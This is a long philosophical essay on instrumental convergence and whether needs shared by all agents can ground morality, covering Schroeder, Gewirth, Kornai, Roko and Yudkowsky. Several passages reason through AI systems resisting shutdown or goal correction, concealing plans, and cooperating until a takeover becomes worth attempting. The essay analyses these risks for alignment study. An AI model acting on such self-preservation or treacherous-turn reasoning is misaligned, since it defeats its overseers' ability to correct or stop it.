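Evers asks what "doing nothing" could mean. If it means sitting still, nobody could ever have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. If it means carrying on with whatever one was doing, nobody could have a reason to carry on. If it means doing anything other than the action in question, then giving Katie £99 counts as doing nothing when the action is giving her £100, and the extra pound may not make what the giver wants any more likely. If no baseline is the correct one, a person might have a reason to stop torturing a cat relative to one baseline but not relative to another, with no further fact about whether he has a reason.

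He also doubts that the desires of an arbitrary agent would favour helping Katie. Most things people want, such as an ice cream or a visit to their parents, have so little to do with her troubles that helping her won't make them any likelier than doing something else would. He thinks even Mary's case fails if the proposition is some abstract truth of metaphysics. His argument for this is loose, because the two chances he sets equal are not her chances of getting shoes with and without the belief. A difference of one in a billion between those last two chances would satisfy Schroeder's definition. But Schroeder needs the difference always to favour believing the truth, and Evers is right to ask what guarantees that.

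McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, gives an example in which a true belief doesn't help. McPherson's keys are in the kitchen, but he wrongly thinks that Amy, who is far away, has them. If he also wrongly thinks that Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find his keys. If he knew where she was, he would keep looking elsewhere. With enough ingenuity, one can tell such a story about any belief. So if a belief promotes a desire whenever there is a remote possibility that it will help satisfy it, Mary has as good a reason to believe falsehoods as truths.

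McPherson calls the general result "explosion", meaning that every consideration becomes a reason for everyone to do everything. Schroeder wrote that someone who wants to get home on time has a reason to do anything that has "some chance" of getting him there. Scratching his ear and trying to drive off a cliff both have some chance of that, if only through a very unlikely quantum event. If an account is loose enough for Katie's need to explain why helping her serves every agent's desires, her need can probably also explain why harming her does. Bradley surely has some aim that the dancing would help with, so on this account he too has a reason to go to the party, and the contrast that was supposed to support the theory disappears.

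Schroeder's defence is that people are bad at noticing very weak reasons. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that on Schroeder's theory a person has a reason to eat his car, since it contains some useful nutrients. Schroeder can explain why this sounds false. Telling somebody that there is a reason to do something suggests that the reason is worth considering, and this one is not. The reviewer finds the explanation convincing if one grants Schroeder's premises, including that a strong desire can give rise to a very weak reason.

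This view does not help with Gregory's main complaint. Friends make for a comfortable journey partly because the government maintains the road to his office and partly because the insides of cars stay dry. By Schroeder's definition, each of these facts is a reason for him to make friends. Gregory replies that they aren't even weak reasons to make friends, because they aren't the kind of fact one could weigh for or against it.

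Promotion therefore gives too few universal reasons on a strict reading and too many on a loose one. McPherson says any repair would have to pick out some universal reasons without letting in all the rest, show why this way of relating facts to desires is the right one, and produce something close to ordinary morality. He doesn't believe Schroeder can do all of this. The last requirement looks hardest, because promotion has no moral content of its own and there is no obvious reason why loosening it should favour kindness over cruelty.

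Convergent instrumental goals do not have to resemble ordinary morality, and they come much closer to meeting the first requirement. Resisting shutdown helps both the chess player and the pi calculator achieve their goals, while self-destruction would help neither. Helping Katie has no such consistent effect on other goals. A claim of convergence needs an action that helps with nearly every goal and whose opposite helps with hardly any, and we can find one without loosening what counts as promoting a goal.

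The baseline still matters a little, because a chess robot that nobody is threatening will stay on if it does nothing. By Schroeder's definition, it therefore has no reason to stay on until somebody tries to turn it off. This odd result comes more from the definition than from any fact about robots, though Nathaniel Sharadin has used rival theories of promotion to attack Bostrom's argument itself.

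### Can weight be independent of desire?

The man who wants a comfortable journey has a reason not to commit murder, but others could not rely on it to restrain him. Suppose that he stands to inherit a house from his victim and is sure that he won't be caught. A Humean would naturally weigh his reasons by what Schroeder calls proportionalism, on which a reason is stronger the more the agent wants the outcome and the more the action promotes it. Refraining from murder improves the man's chance of a comfortable journey by three percentage points, while murder makes it almost certain that he will get a house he wants far more, so on this view he has a much stronger reason to commit the murder.

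Schroeder therefore rejects proportionalism. In his view, the weight of a reason is the weight that it would be correct to place on it, and correctness depends on reasons of the right kind. The right kind of reasons for any activity are those that people have because they are engaged in it. Anyone playing chess has reason to follow the rules, so the rules settle which moves are correct, even if a player is offered a bribe to move a rook diagonally. Placing weight on reasons is deciding what to do, which every agent does, so only reasons that every agent has can settle how much a consideration weighs. Ryan's dislike of Katie can't reduce the weight of his reason to help her, because not everyone shares it.

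Evers replies with an example about choosing ice cream. He likes chocolate and vanilla equally, but he had chocolate yesterday and enjoys some variety, so he gives more weight to his liking for vanilla. That is an excellent reason for doing so, but plainly not one that every agent has. He adds that the theory gives different results depending on how an activity is described. He is deciding what to do, as every agent does, but he is also deciding about an ice cream, which few agents are doing at any given moment. The theory doesn't explain why the first description should be the one that counts.

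Evers also objects to Schroeder's rule for comparing sets of reasons. Under this rule, one set outweighs another if the other is empty. Otherwise, it outweighs the other if the reasons for giving it more weight outweigh the reasons for giving the other more weight, and the comparison is repeated until one side has no reasons left. Schroeder based the rule on cases in which one piece of evidence undercuts another. For example, you see Tom hurry out of the library and pull a book from under his shirt, but Tom has an identical twin, and perhaps they have a third identical brother. Each brother weakens your evidence that Tom is the thief, but none of them eliminates it. Evers infers that a reason can lose only some of its weight, so checking which side still has reasons left won't tell us which is stronger, and we would already need to know the weights.

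The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Schroeder can't get rid of proportionalism anyway. Suppose you have a 50 per cent chance of getting something you want. One action would lower it to 49 per cent and another would raise it to 51. By Schroeder's own definition, you have no reason for the first and some reason for the second, so the second must have the greater weight. For any two actions that would give you different chances, we can imagine a starting chance between the two, from which only the better action has a reason in its favour. It would be very strange if merely moving the starting chance reversed the order.

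This is a good argument, though it proves less than its name suggests. It shows that when only one desire is involved, the better means must have the greater weight, but not that weight rises in exact proportion. That is still a problem for a theory on which weight does not depend on how well an action serves a desire. McPherson adds that Schroeder's account of weight presupposes agent-neutral reasons, so it fails if the account of those reasons fails.

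Proportionalism is less of a threat to convergent instrumental goals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a calculation by Friday, and an engineer will switch it off on Thursday. It has no chance of finishing if it does nothing, and an 80 per cent chance if it resists. If the weight of a reason is the strength of the desire behind it, *s*, multiplied by the rise in probability, the machine's reason to resist has a weight of 0.8*s*. By the same measure, the walker's reason not to commit murder has 3 per cent of the strength of his wish for a comfortable journey. Self-preservation can be a very strong reason without any special theory of weight, because it has most of the strength of whatever the agent most wants.

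By the same calculation, the reason to resist can never weigh more than *s*, because an action cannot raise a probability by more than 1. If burning itself out tonight would give the machine a 90 per cent chance of finishing, it ought to do that instead. A million other possible goals would also have given the machine a reason to survive, but that doesn't add to the reason it has. Susan's reason to visit the lounge may be stronger because she has two desires that support it, but desires she doesn't have do not strengthen it.

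### Getting out of a near-universal ought

Schroeder's critics have the most success against his claims about moral reasons, which he hoped would apply to every possible agent. McPherson considers two weaker claims that Schroeder left open, that these reasons are shared by all possible human beings or only by the people "around here", and thinks that neither does much to solve the problem. But Bostrom and Omohundro claimed only an ought that applies to most agents, with exceptions. Schroeder's idea that different desires can support the same reason explains how such an ought could exist even if those agents have no desire in common.

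It also explains why the ought is so hard to escape. The chess player could lose its reason to stay in existence by adopting the goal of switching itself off, but its present goal gives it a reason to resist that change, like any other change of goal. An agent with only one final goal will seldom have any reason to give it up. The woman with the plane ticket is freer in this respect, because she might cancel her visit for any number of good reasons.

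Evers thinks that this would not satisfy Kant in any case. As Kant and many others understand it, a moral reason is independent of all the agent's desires, not just of any particular one. Evers borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. We condemn a criminal without first finding out what he wanted, and if we learned that his crimes had served his desires perfectly, we still wouldn't say that he ought to have committed them. But if we learned that letting the engineer switch the chess player off was the surest way to more good chess, because he was about to install a faster processor, we would take back our advice that it should resist.

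## The view that morality follows from what every agent needs

Even if nearly every agent has a reason to stay in existence, it is a reason for each agent to look after itself. Some philosophers nevertheless argue that because every agent needs a certain thing, agents owe something to one another. As Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, these arguments tend to reach conclusions that people would welcome anyway, such as that we should help others or cooperate with them. Bostrom began with the same sort of need and arrived at machines that take every resource within reach. Need alone can't explain the difference, so the welcome conclusions must depend on something that the philosophers added.

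### Help, fair shares and respect

Kant thought we have a duty to help others at least sometimes. On a common interpretation that Sharadin reports, his argument starts from people's limited strength and knowledge, which mean that whatever they want, they will sometimes need help to get it. Each therefore has reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help. But a man who accepts lifts and never offers any still lives in the same helpful world as his neighbours, as long as his meanness doesn't change how they behave. To get from his need to a duty, Kant has to add that the man may act only on a policy he could will for everyone. Even then, the argument doesn't seem to apply to an agent that will never need help. A machine that generates its own electricity and repairs its own hardware could will that nobody ever helps anybody, and lose nothing by it. Kant could answer that no agent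 can be certain it will never need help, but a very capable one might think the risk too small to matter. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) makes a similar objection to Gilbert Harman, who thought that only people who share our cooperative intentions have moral obligations. On Harman's view, powerful and selfish people who don't need to cooperate with us would have none, which Smith considers plainly false.

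The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people want whatever else they want, such as rights, liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. He asked how people would distribute them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or what they value, and concluded that they would guarantee basic rights and make the worst position as good as possible. The veil is an assumption beyond shared needs, and it may not be enough to support his conclusion. Suppose the chess player and the pi calculator must divide a data centre. One scheme gives 90 machines to one of them and 10 to the other, and a less efficient scheme gives each of them 40. If the calculator knows that it will get the 90, it prefers the unequal scheme. Behind the veil, it has an even chance of 90 or 10, an average of 50, so it still prefers that scheme if the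 number of digits it calculates is proportional to its number of machines. Rawls therefore also needs a reason for caution. In the second edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he redefined primary goods as what citizens need as free people and members of society, rather than what every rational human being wants. A machine might not be a citizen in this sense.

Korsgaard argues that all rational agents, whatever their goals, have reason to value their own capacity for having goals, and that being an agent therefore commits them to morality. But the pi calculator has reason to value only having its current goal, since the ability to choose a different one could lead it to stop calculating. An agent that does value its capacity to set ends might also value it only as its own. Korsgaard needs to add that the capacity matters because of what it is, so that an agent who values its own capacity must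 value that of others too. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, examines her theory along with other attempts to derive moral norms from the nature of agency, and finds that they rest on implausible assumptions about what agents are. He also presses the "shmagency" objection that if moral rules bind only agents, something could avoid them by being a "shmagent", which resembles an agent but lacks whichever feature produces the rules.

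Leffler then defends a more modest view, that we have reason to cooperate with other cooperative agents so that each of us can satisfy our desires. He bases these reasons on what idealised versions of us would want, which is again more than we need in order to act.

Smith hopes to reach moral requirements that apply to every reflective agent, including those that have no need to cooperate. He thinks that "agent", like "parasite", names a kind that comes with its own standard for ranking its members. A good parasite feeds successfully off its host, and a good agent reliably does what it has reason to do. But a parasite can be excellent of its kind while ruining another creature's life, and an agent that calculates digits of pi wouldn't obviously become kinder by getting better at planning. To rule this out, Smith needs a theory on which an ideal agent's reasons include moral ones. He proposes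 judging theories of reasons by how few assumptions they require and how robustly their ideal agents would keep and use their abilities, and he believes that the best theory will include moral requirements.

### From a purpose to a right

Alan Gewirth, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought that he could reach duties to others without adding any moral assumption. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he began with someone who admits only to acting for purposes and to being able to reason. Following a book on the argument by Deryck Beyleveld, Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives its main steps, which come to this:

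1. I act, or intend to act, voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it enough to pursue it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose whatever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, even if nobody else has such a right.
6. Other agents have a right to their freedom and well-being.
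7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the rights to freedom and well-being of those their actions affect, as well as their own. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents it as a revision of the golden rule. The golden rule requires people to treat others as they would wish to be treated, so its requirements can vary with their wishes. Gewirth's principle concerns only what people need in order to act at all.

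Gewirth argues throughout from the agent's own point of view. At step 5, he asserts only that the agent must claim a right or else contradict itself, not that the agent has one. He therefore doesn't need to assume that the agent accepts any moral rule or even has an everyday notion of good and bad.

Kornai regards freedom and well-being as a subset of Omohundro's drives. He notes, however, that step 3 is stronger than anything Omohundro or Bostrom claimed, because Gewirth thought that agents can't act without these goods. If so, the goods would fall under Kant's principle about indispensable means, which didn't cover the pi calculator's second machine. Requiring that goods be indispensable also shortens the list. The calculator needs only a small part of the world's power to calculate, so step 3 gives it no claim to the rest. Even the goods on the shorter list may not be strictly necessary.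 Gewirth distinguished control over a particular act from the long-term ability to control one's behaviour, which a person loses through imprisonment or slavery. But a prisoner can still act, for example by writing letters or planning an escape.

Step 5 is harder to defend. Gewirth means a claim right, which puts other agents under a duty. A chess player needs to keep his king safe to win, but he doesn't think his opponent has a duty to leave it alone. The pi calculator could take the same attitude to its electricity. It could accept, without contradicting itself, that it needs the electricity and that other agents have no reason to let it keep it.

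*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) quotes Gewirth's defence from his book. The defence relies on a principle related to "ought" implies "can". If I ought to do something, he argued, then I ought to be free to do it, and my capacity to do it "ought not to be interfered with". An agent that thinks it ought to protect its freedom must therefore think that others ought not to take that freedom away. Gewirth accepted that the agent makes these judgements from its own standpoint, but he thought they were necessary because anything that acts for purposes has to make them.

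He also said that both oughts have the same sense and the same criterion, which causes trouble for his defence. The calculator ought to protect its electricity because it will then produce more digits. By that criterion, saying that the chess player "ought not" to take the electricity means only that there will be fewer digits if it does. The chess player can agree and take it anyway, since it doesn't care about digits. If the second ought is to give the chess player a reason, it needs a criterion that matters to the chess player, and then it no longer follows from the first. Foot's bank robbers avoided making this sort of claim on the shopkeeper.

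Steps 6 and 7 extend the argument to all agents, but this does not help. Even if each agent must claim its own freedom by the standard of its own goals, none has yet granted any other agent's claim. Each could consistently recognise that the others' claims are just like its own and still try to defeat them.

### What the computer proof assumes

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated the argument into formal logic and used Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to verify it. Write *O*(*p*) for "it ought to be the case that *p*". The part of their proof that leads from step 4 to step 5 then depends on three premises and a definition:

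- If *p* is possible and necessarily good for an agent, then *O*(*p*).
- If *O*(*p*), then it ought to be the case that *p* is possible.
- Someone successfully interferes with *p* exactly when *p* is not possible.
- An agent has a right to something exactly when it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with its having it.

Let *p* be "the calculator has freedom and well-being". By the first premise, *p* ought to be the case, so by the second, *p* ought to be possible. By the third, it ought to be the case that nobody interferes, which by definition means the calculator has a right. A laptop can check the proof in under a second.

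The first three lines include material that Gewirth's own argument left out. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that they had to spell out the concepts of goodness and interference and amend "ought implies can" to make the argument valid, and they describe the problems they fixed as minor. But the first premise contains the step that critics dispute. It moves from what is good for a particular agent to what ought to be the case, and the symbol *O* doesn't specify whose goal the ought serves. Someone who doubts that the chess player has any reason to care about the calculator's needs will reject that premise, and the computer check doesn't support it, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

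The third premise also has the odd consequence that if an earthquake buries the calculator and makes its well-being impossible, someone must have interfered with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller showed that the premises are consistent by having the software find a model in which all of them are true. The model contains two possible worlds but only one individual, so it doesn't show how the rights would work when two agents need the same supply of electricity.

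None of this counts against the work as a demonstration of method, which is how its authors present it. The formal version also helps Gewirth's critics by giving them a short list of premises to examine. Kai Nielsen, one such critic, had written that the central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find where the argument failed.

### Kornai's proposal for artificial agents

Kornai wanted to use Gewirth's argument to keep advanced AI systems from threatening humanity. He thought physical safeguards could never be reliable enough. By his estimate, safety requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas physicists know most constants of nature to only nine or ten digits. Mathematical proof can be more reliable. For example, we can be sure that no machine, however intelligent, will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, even if we don't know its goals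 or how it works. Kornai hoped to bind machines to Gewirth's principle in the same way. He wanted to give them something like the doctor's rule of doing no harm, not a complete morality. Since mathematicians also make mistakes, he called for a formal proof that a computer could check.

Unlike a machine that tries to square the circle, which will fail, a machine that takes someone's electricity may succeed. A proof of Gewirth's principle would show only that the machine had contradicted itself. Kornai concedes that this is a fairly mild penalty and that people live with contradictions all the time, as when someone thinks "I know I shouldn't, but" and reaches for the cheesecake. He also cites Robert Nozick's remark that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can go on happily believing what he believed before.

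Kornai's answer is that more rational machines would restrain the others. The philosopher E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence", but Kornai welcomes that result because it would mean that the most competent machines are also the best behaved. He hopes to secure it with a further theorem, that no system of logic can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Machines that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage. Kornai calls these remarks speculative and does not prove the theorem. Even if it were true, a machine could gain the advantage by using the stronger logic, whether or not it acted on everything it proved.

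A machine might also accept the principle but deny that it applies to human beings. People have often denied their enemies rights by declaring them subhuman, and few people worry about the freedom of goldfish. Kornai suggests that people could make a better impression on machines by treating one another better, that designers could build the ability to recognise agents deep into the machines, or that someone might prove that any agent ought to have this ability. The formal proof avoids the problem by assuming that whatever is an agent from its own point of view is an agent from everyone's. That assumption settles who has the rights without giving a machine a way to identify them.

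Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, present a later version of this view as an alternative to training AI systems to follow human values. They object that people disagree about values, and that an improving system will get better at evading any rule imposed from outside. They would rather base safety on the system's reasoning, which should improve as well. They propose starting with systems that can affect their surroundings only by proving theorems, and they admit that much of the programme is still a plan.

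Kornai and colleagues also discuss a difficulty they name after Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. People can't hold their breath until they die, because an older part of the brain takes over. Similarly, a machine might contain one component that proves theorems and another that seeks digits of pi. The machine could prove Gewirth's principle and still break it if the second component controlled its actions. Kornai and colleagues see no easy solution and want to experiment with different designs. But if engineers have to put the theorem prover in charge, the machine's restraint comes from their decision and not from its needs as an agent.

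This also weakens Kornai's earlier claim that a flawless version of Gewirth's argument would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to follow it. Bostrom could accept the proof and still think that a machine intelligent in his sense might ignore it.

### Roko's universal instrumental values

In 2008, the blogger Roko Mijic proposed that we adopt as final goals whatever most agents would pursue as means. He called these goals "universal instrumental values" and thought they would be more objective than the usual lists of human goods, such as life, pleasure and knowledge, because they wouldn't depend on the tastes of one species.

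The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Invisible Frameworks*, a blog post of 22 August 2008, that no action suits every possible mind. Whatever a button does, there could be a mind whose only goal is not to press it. He accepted that if we decide how much weight to give each possible mind, we can probably find buttons that a large majority would press, such as one that supplies free energy. But the values are then not universal, and somebody has to choose the weights.

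His next objection was that people who pursue means for their own sake lose sight of what the means were for. In his *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate hears that an earthquake has destroyed it, and no longer has a use for his car keys. Driving is useful to almost anyone who wants to get somewhere, so it looks like a good candidate for a final goal on Roko's proposal, but a person who adopted it would drive around with no destination.

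Yudkowsky added that the proposal counts the same benefit twice. Suppose a bar of chocolate is worth 10 points to a shopper. She is certain to get one if she walks to the corner shop and has a 90 per cent chance if she drives to the supermarket, so walking scores 10 and driving scores 9. If she now makes driving a final goal worth 9 points, it scores 18, so she drives even though this makes her less likely to get any chocolate. She would drive even if every shop in town had run out, because driving would still score 9.

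Yudkowsky asked on what grounds Roko might exclude driving from his list when he had included creativity. He suspected that Roko was choosing the means that appealed to him and finding reasons to reject the rest. A commenter offered a less pleasant candidate, destroying all other agents whose goals might conflict with one's own.

One could say in Roko's favour that means sometimes become ends. Food, health and status helped our ancestors to reproduce, and we now want them for their own sake. This explains how we came to have some of our final goals. But our ancestors did not choose these goals because most possible agents would find them useful, and the explanation gives us no reason to adopt other goals on that basis.

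Yudkowsky's deepest objection was that "most agents do this" is a reason to adopt a new final goal only for someone who already cares about universality. An agent that wants only paperclips may know that most agents find travel useful, and may travel often itself, but it won't start to value travel for its own sake. Yudkowsky compared Roko with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only that each heap of pebbles contains a prime number. To them, "7 times 13" is a decisive argument against a heap of 91. Roko would ask why it matters whether a heap is prime, but it hadn't occurred to him to ask why it matters whether a means is widely useful. We can say definitely how many agents do something once we decide how much weight to give each agent, but we can also say definitely how much health there is in a certain place once we define health precisely. Roko's values therefore aren't more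 objective than health in that sense.

Roko's proposal also conflicts with one of the convergent goals. Almost any agent has reason to keep its final goals as they are, but he was asking agents to replace theirs with whatever most agents pursue. If most agents followed this advice, they would have to value keeping their goals, including those that conflict with his.

In the comments, Roko objected that Yudkowsky was setting a standard that nothing could meet. If a moral theory is objective only when every possible computer program accepts it, then a program that answers "I disagree" to everything would refute every theory. Roko was right about that standard, which even arithmetic would fail, but Yudkowsky had not said that a true morality must persuade every mind. He had mentioned the minds that disagree to show that Roko's values lacked the universal appeal that was meant to recommend them.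 When Carl Shulman objected that agents with opposed goals would not want one another to gain these means, Roko explained that he had meant his claim of agreement to cover only each agent considered in isolation.

After long thought, Roko wrote that the criticism was largely correct. He accepted that preferring universal values is itself a preference, which a person could reject. He now called the concept of objective morality "nonsense". He thought one might still be able to identify some values as "objectively canonical", but wondered who would care. He still thought the exercise was useful because it made concrete an attitude among transhumanists that he called techno-worship. He had already said that he would not build his idea into an AI system, because using untested philosophy in this way would be far too dangerous, and that designers should try to give such a system the values people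 already have.

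## The view that shared drives set agents against each other

Roko asked how many agents would want the same means. Other writers have asked what happens when several of those agents live in the same world. Many of them expect a fight, and they are worried because they agree that nearly every agent ought to protect itself and gather resources if it is to achieve its goal.

Omohundro opened his 2008 paper by arguing that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He claimed that, unless its designers take great care, even a chess robot will gather resources without regard for people's safety. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, also treat the harm as a side effect. On this view, a robot whose only goal is to play chess would harm people by taking electricity they were using.

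Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) give the starkest version of the case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a new AI system, far more intelligent than people, that cares about many strange things, none of which is best served by people being happy, alive and free. "The issue is not malice, but indifference," they write. If some of its goals can never be fully satisfied, the system can always use more matter and energy, so it would rather share the universe with as few rivals as possible. People who have built one such system can build another, so it has a reason to stop them, and to act quickly because it doesn't control when they will do so. It would also prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week. It also has reason to hide what it is doing until people can no longer interfere.

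This argument holds whatever the strange things are. Yudkowsky had made the same point more briefly in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on his blog. A paperclip maximiser (an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible) doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could in principle build a system that cares about people, but they think a race to build systems that don't care would probably end in disaster, whatever those systems wanted.

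### What "acquire resources" tells each agent to do

An agent-relative aim refers to the agent who has it, such as "that I survive". If the chess player and the pi calculator both adopt that aim, they have different aims described in the same words, and it may be possible for only one of them to succeed, as when Kant's two rulers each wanted Milan for himself. "Acquire resources" works the same way, because the chess player would want the resources for chess and the calculator would want them for computing digits.

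Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, based his objection to Roko on this point. He asked Roko to consider one agent that wants to maximize suffering and minimize pleasure, and another that wants the reverse. Each has reason to seek the capabilities on Omohundro's list, but wants them for agents that share its values. Either might even prefer that agents had less capability overall, if that served its ends better.

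Roko replied that he had meant each agent considered in isolation, which saves his claim but makes it useless for finding common limits. A thousand castaways, each alone on an island, might all agree that they should gather every coconut within reach. On one shared island, they could still agree on this while fighting over the coconuts. By the test of content, then, "acquire resources" is much more like "save yourself" than "put out the fire".

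Unlike Shulman's two agents, the chess player and the calculator don't want opposite things. They don't have to be selfish to conflict, either. Two calculators that each want as many digits as possible, and don't care who calculates them, are allies. The weaker might hand over its hardware to the stronger, like the AI in the LessWrong Wiki that makes way for a more capable one with the same goals. If each instead wants to calculate as many digits as possible itself, they are competitors, even though their goals are worded identically. The chess player and the calculator compete whether or not the calculator cares who does the calculating, because a machine that is busy with chess produces no digits.

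### One hundred units

Suppose there are 100 units of computing power and nobody can make any more. With one unit, the calculator can produce a billion digits or the chess player can play a thousand games. If the calculator holds *x* units, it produces *x* billion digits and the chess player plays (100 − *x*) thousand games. Every extra billion digits means a thousand fewer games, so the best outcome for each agent is the worst for the other.

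A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. *Game Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* reports a proof that power is scarce in such games, meaning roughly that the players cannot all have a lot of it at once. There is also a partial result that power isn't scarce when all the players receive the same payoff. Most real situations lie between these extremes, where the connection between shared goals and scarce power is still a hypothesis.

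A fixed stock of resources doesn't guarantee a constant-sum game, because the payoffs in game theory measure how much each player values the result. *Zero Sum Is a Misnomer* points out that theft only transfers property, but the thief may value what he gains much less than the victim values what he loses. Suppose that each agent's achievement rises with the square root of its share, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. An agent would then score 10 with all 100 units and about 7.1 with half of them. A coin toss for the whole stock would give each agent an average score of only 5, so both would rather divide the units equally than gamble. In the original example, where achievement rises in proportion to the share, they would have no preference between the two.

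Even so, each would prefer 51 units to 50. Bostrom thought this could be true of an agent with a very modest goal. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the AI gives up nothing to get those resources and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

Suppose the computing power were replaced with 100 facts about how to keep processors cool, each of which lets any agent that knows it run a little faster. The calculator and the chess player could both learn all 100 without giving anything up, so they would no longer be in conflict, even though their goals would be as different as before.

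Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Omohundro's chess robot seeks money for chess books and tutors, a mix of rival and non-rival goods. Any number of players can learn the openings in a book, but two players can't spend the same money or hire the same tutor for private lessons at the same time. Bostrom's five convergent goals, and the self-copying that Omohundro also recommends to his chess player, divide as follows.

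| Convergent goal | Can both agents have it in full? | How conflict can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | No, if the stock is fixed | Each unit serves one goal or the other |
| Making copies | No, if hardware is limited | Every copy needs something to run on |
| Self-preservation | Yes | Both need the same power supply, or one is a danger to the other |
| Goal-content integrity | Yes | One would gain by changing the other's goal |
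| Cognitive enhancement | Yes for knowledge, no for hardware | One learns how to defeat the other |
| Technological perfection | Yes for designs, no for materials | One agent's invention harms the other |

Only part of the list is rival in itself, which is less bleak than "everyone wants the same things" suggests. But the non-rival goals are harmless only while the agents have nothing else to compete for. If the calculator and the chess player share the facts about cooling but also want the same 100 units, anything the calculator learns about breaking into computers threatens the chess player. Bostrom made a similar point about technology. Mechanised looms made cloth production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reasons to oppose them. Shulman's remark that an agent might want others to be less capable therefore also applies to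 knowledge that helps them compete for something rival.

Researchers have tested a version of this view with two simulated agents on a three-by-three grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, with unrelated final goals. They measured how well placed each agent was to achieve a range of possible goals, and found that the agents' interests in where to be tended to conflict. They then tried larger grids, and *Summary of the sequence* reports that the agents in their examples tended to compete unless the experimenters actively tried to align their final goals. These results give the pessimists limited support. Agents on a grid have places to occupy but no facts about cooling to share, so the experiments are better evidence about the rival goals in the table than about the others.

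### Why neither agent comes round

People whose goals conflict sometimes settle the dispute by changing what they want. As an example of a change in goals, Bostrom describes someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. An agent that protects its final goals can't settle disputes by changing them.

An agent also has a reason to change other agents' goals. Suppose the chess player and the calculator hold 50 units each. If the chess player could rewrite the calculator's goal, all 100 units would go toward chess, just as if it had seized the calculator's half. The calculator has the same reason to rewrite the chess player's goal. Both could keep their goals if they agreed to leave each other's alone, but each would do better by successfully breaking the agreement.

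The dispute is more one-sided when the other party is the engineer who built the machine. Suppose she wanted a calculator that would stop after a trillion digits but left out the instruction to stop. She would see adding it now as an ordinary repair, though it would prevent the calculator from producing any digits after the trillionth. The calculator may understand that she never wanted so many digits, but its goal is to produce digits, not to do what she meant. Bostrom thought that such an agent would in many situations have reason to eliminate threats to its goal system as well as to itself. The engineer is a threat to the calculator's goal system even if she has no intention of switching the machine off.

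Bostrom observed that an agent might miss good deals because nobody trusts it, and could then have reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. This would help agents with different goals make agreements, provided they can reliably inspect one another's goals.

### Cooperation that stops paying

A pessimist can accept that agents will sometimes cooperate. Bostrom accepted that people might set up incentives so that an agent seeking digits of pi would get the most digits by promoting human welfare, but the agent would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more by harming them. He concluded that relying on instrumental reasons to keep an agent safe is dangerous if the agent is meant to become superintelligent and might gain extreme power.

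An example with invented numbers shows why the turn could be sudden. Suppose that the calculator can expect to produce a trillion digits if it keeps cooperating with its owner. If it tries to take over the world's computers, it will produce 100 trillion if it succeeds and none if it fails. With a chance of success *q*, the attempt has an expected yield of 100*q* trillion digits, so the calculator should cooperate as long as *q* is below 1 per cent. As its abilities improve over several years, *q* might rise from 0.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent without any change in its behaviour. At 1.1 per cent it should attack, and its owner would have had no warning because it had always cooperated before.

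Unlike the employer of Kant's prudent steward, who knows roughly what a steward can do, the calculator's owner may not know *q*. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about concealment, the calculator has reason to keep the owner from learning it.

The test of stability weakens the hope of common limits most here, because an agent's reason to gather resources is more stable than its reason to leave other people's resources alone. Resources are useful to it in almost any situation, but its reason for restraint depends on what other people can do to it, which can change quickly.

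Bostrom's reasoning also works in the other direction, though. A calculator that harms people for the sake of digits should stop as soon as cooperating would produce more of them. Instrumental cooperation depends on circumstances, but it need not end, and a machine whose chance of success never reached 1 per cent would cooperate for as long as it ran. The pessimists therefore need a further reason to expect *q* to rise. They find it in the drives themselves, because an agent that keeps improving itself and gathering resources becomes better able to take over. They can add that the two changes of behaviour differ in their consequences, since people can benefit from a hostile machine becoming cooperative only if they are still alive when it does.

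### The cost of fighting

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about Roko suggested that destroying all rival agents would be useful to almost anybody. Another replied that this rarely happens in nature, because animals usually have more productive things to do than wage war on their own species. On this view, destroying everyone looks like a good plan only to someone who ignores the resources it would take.

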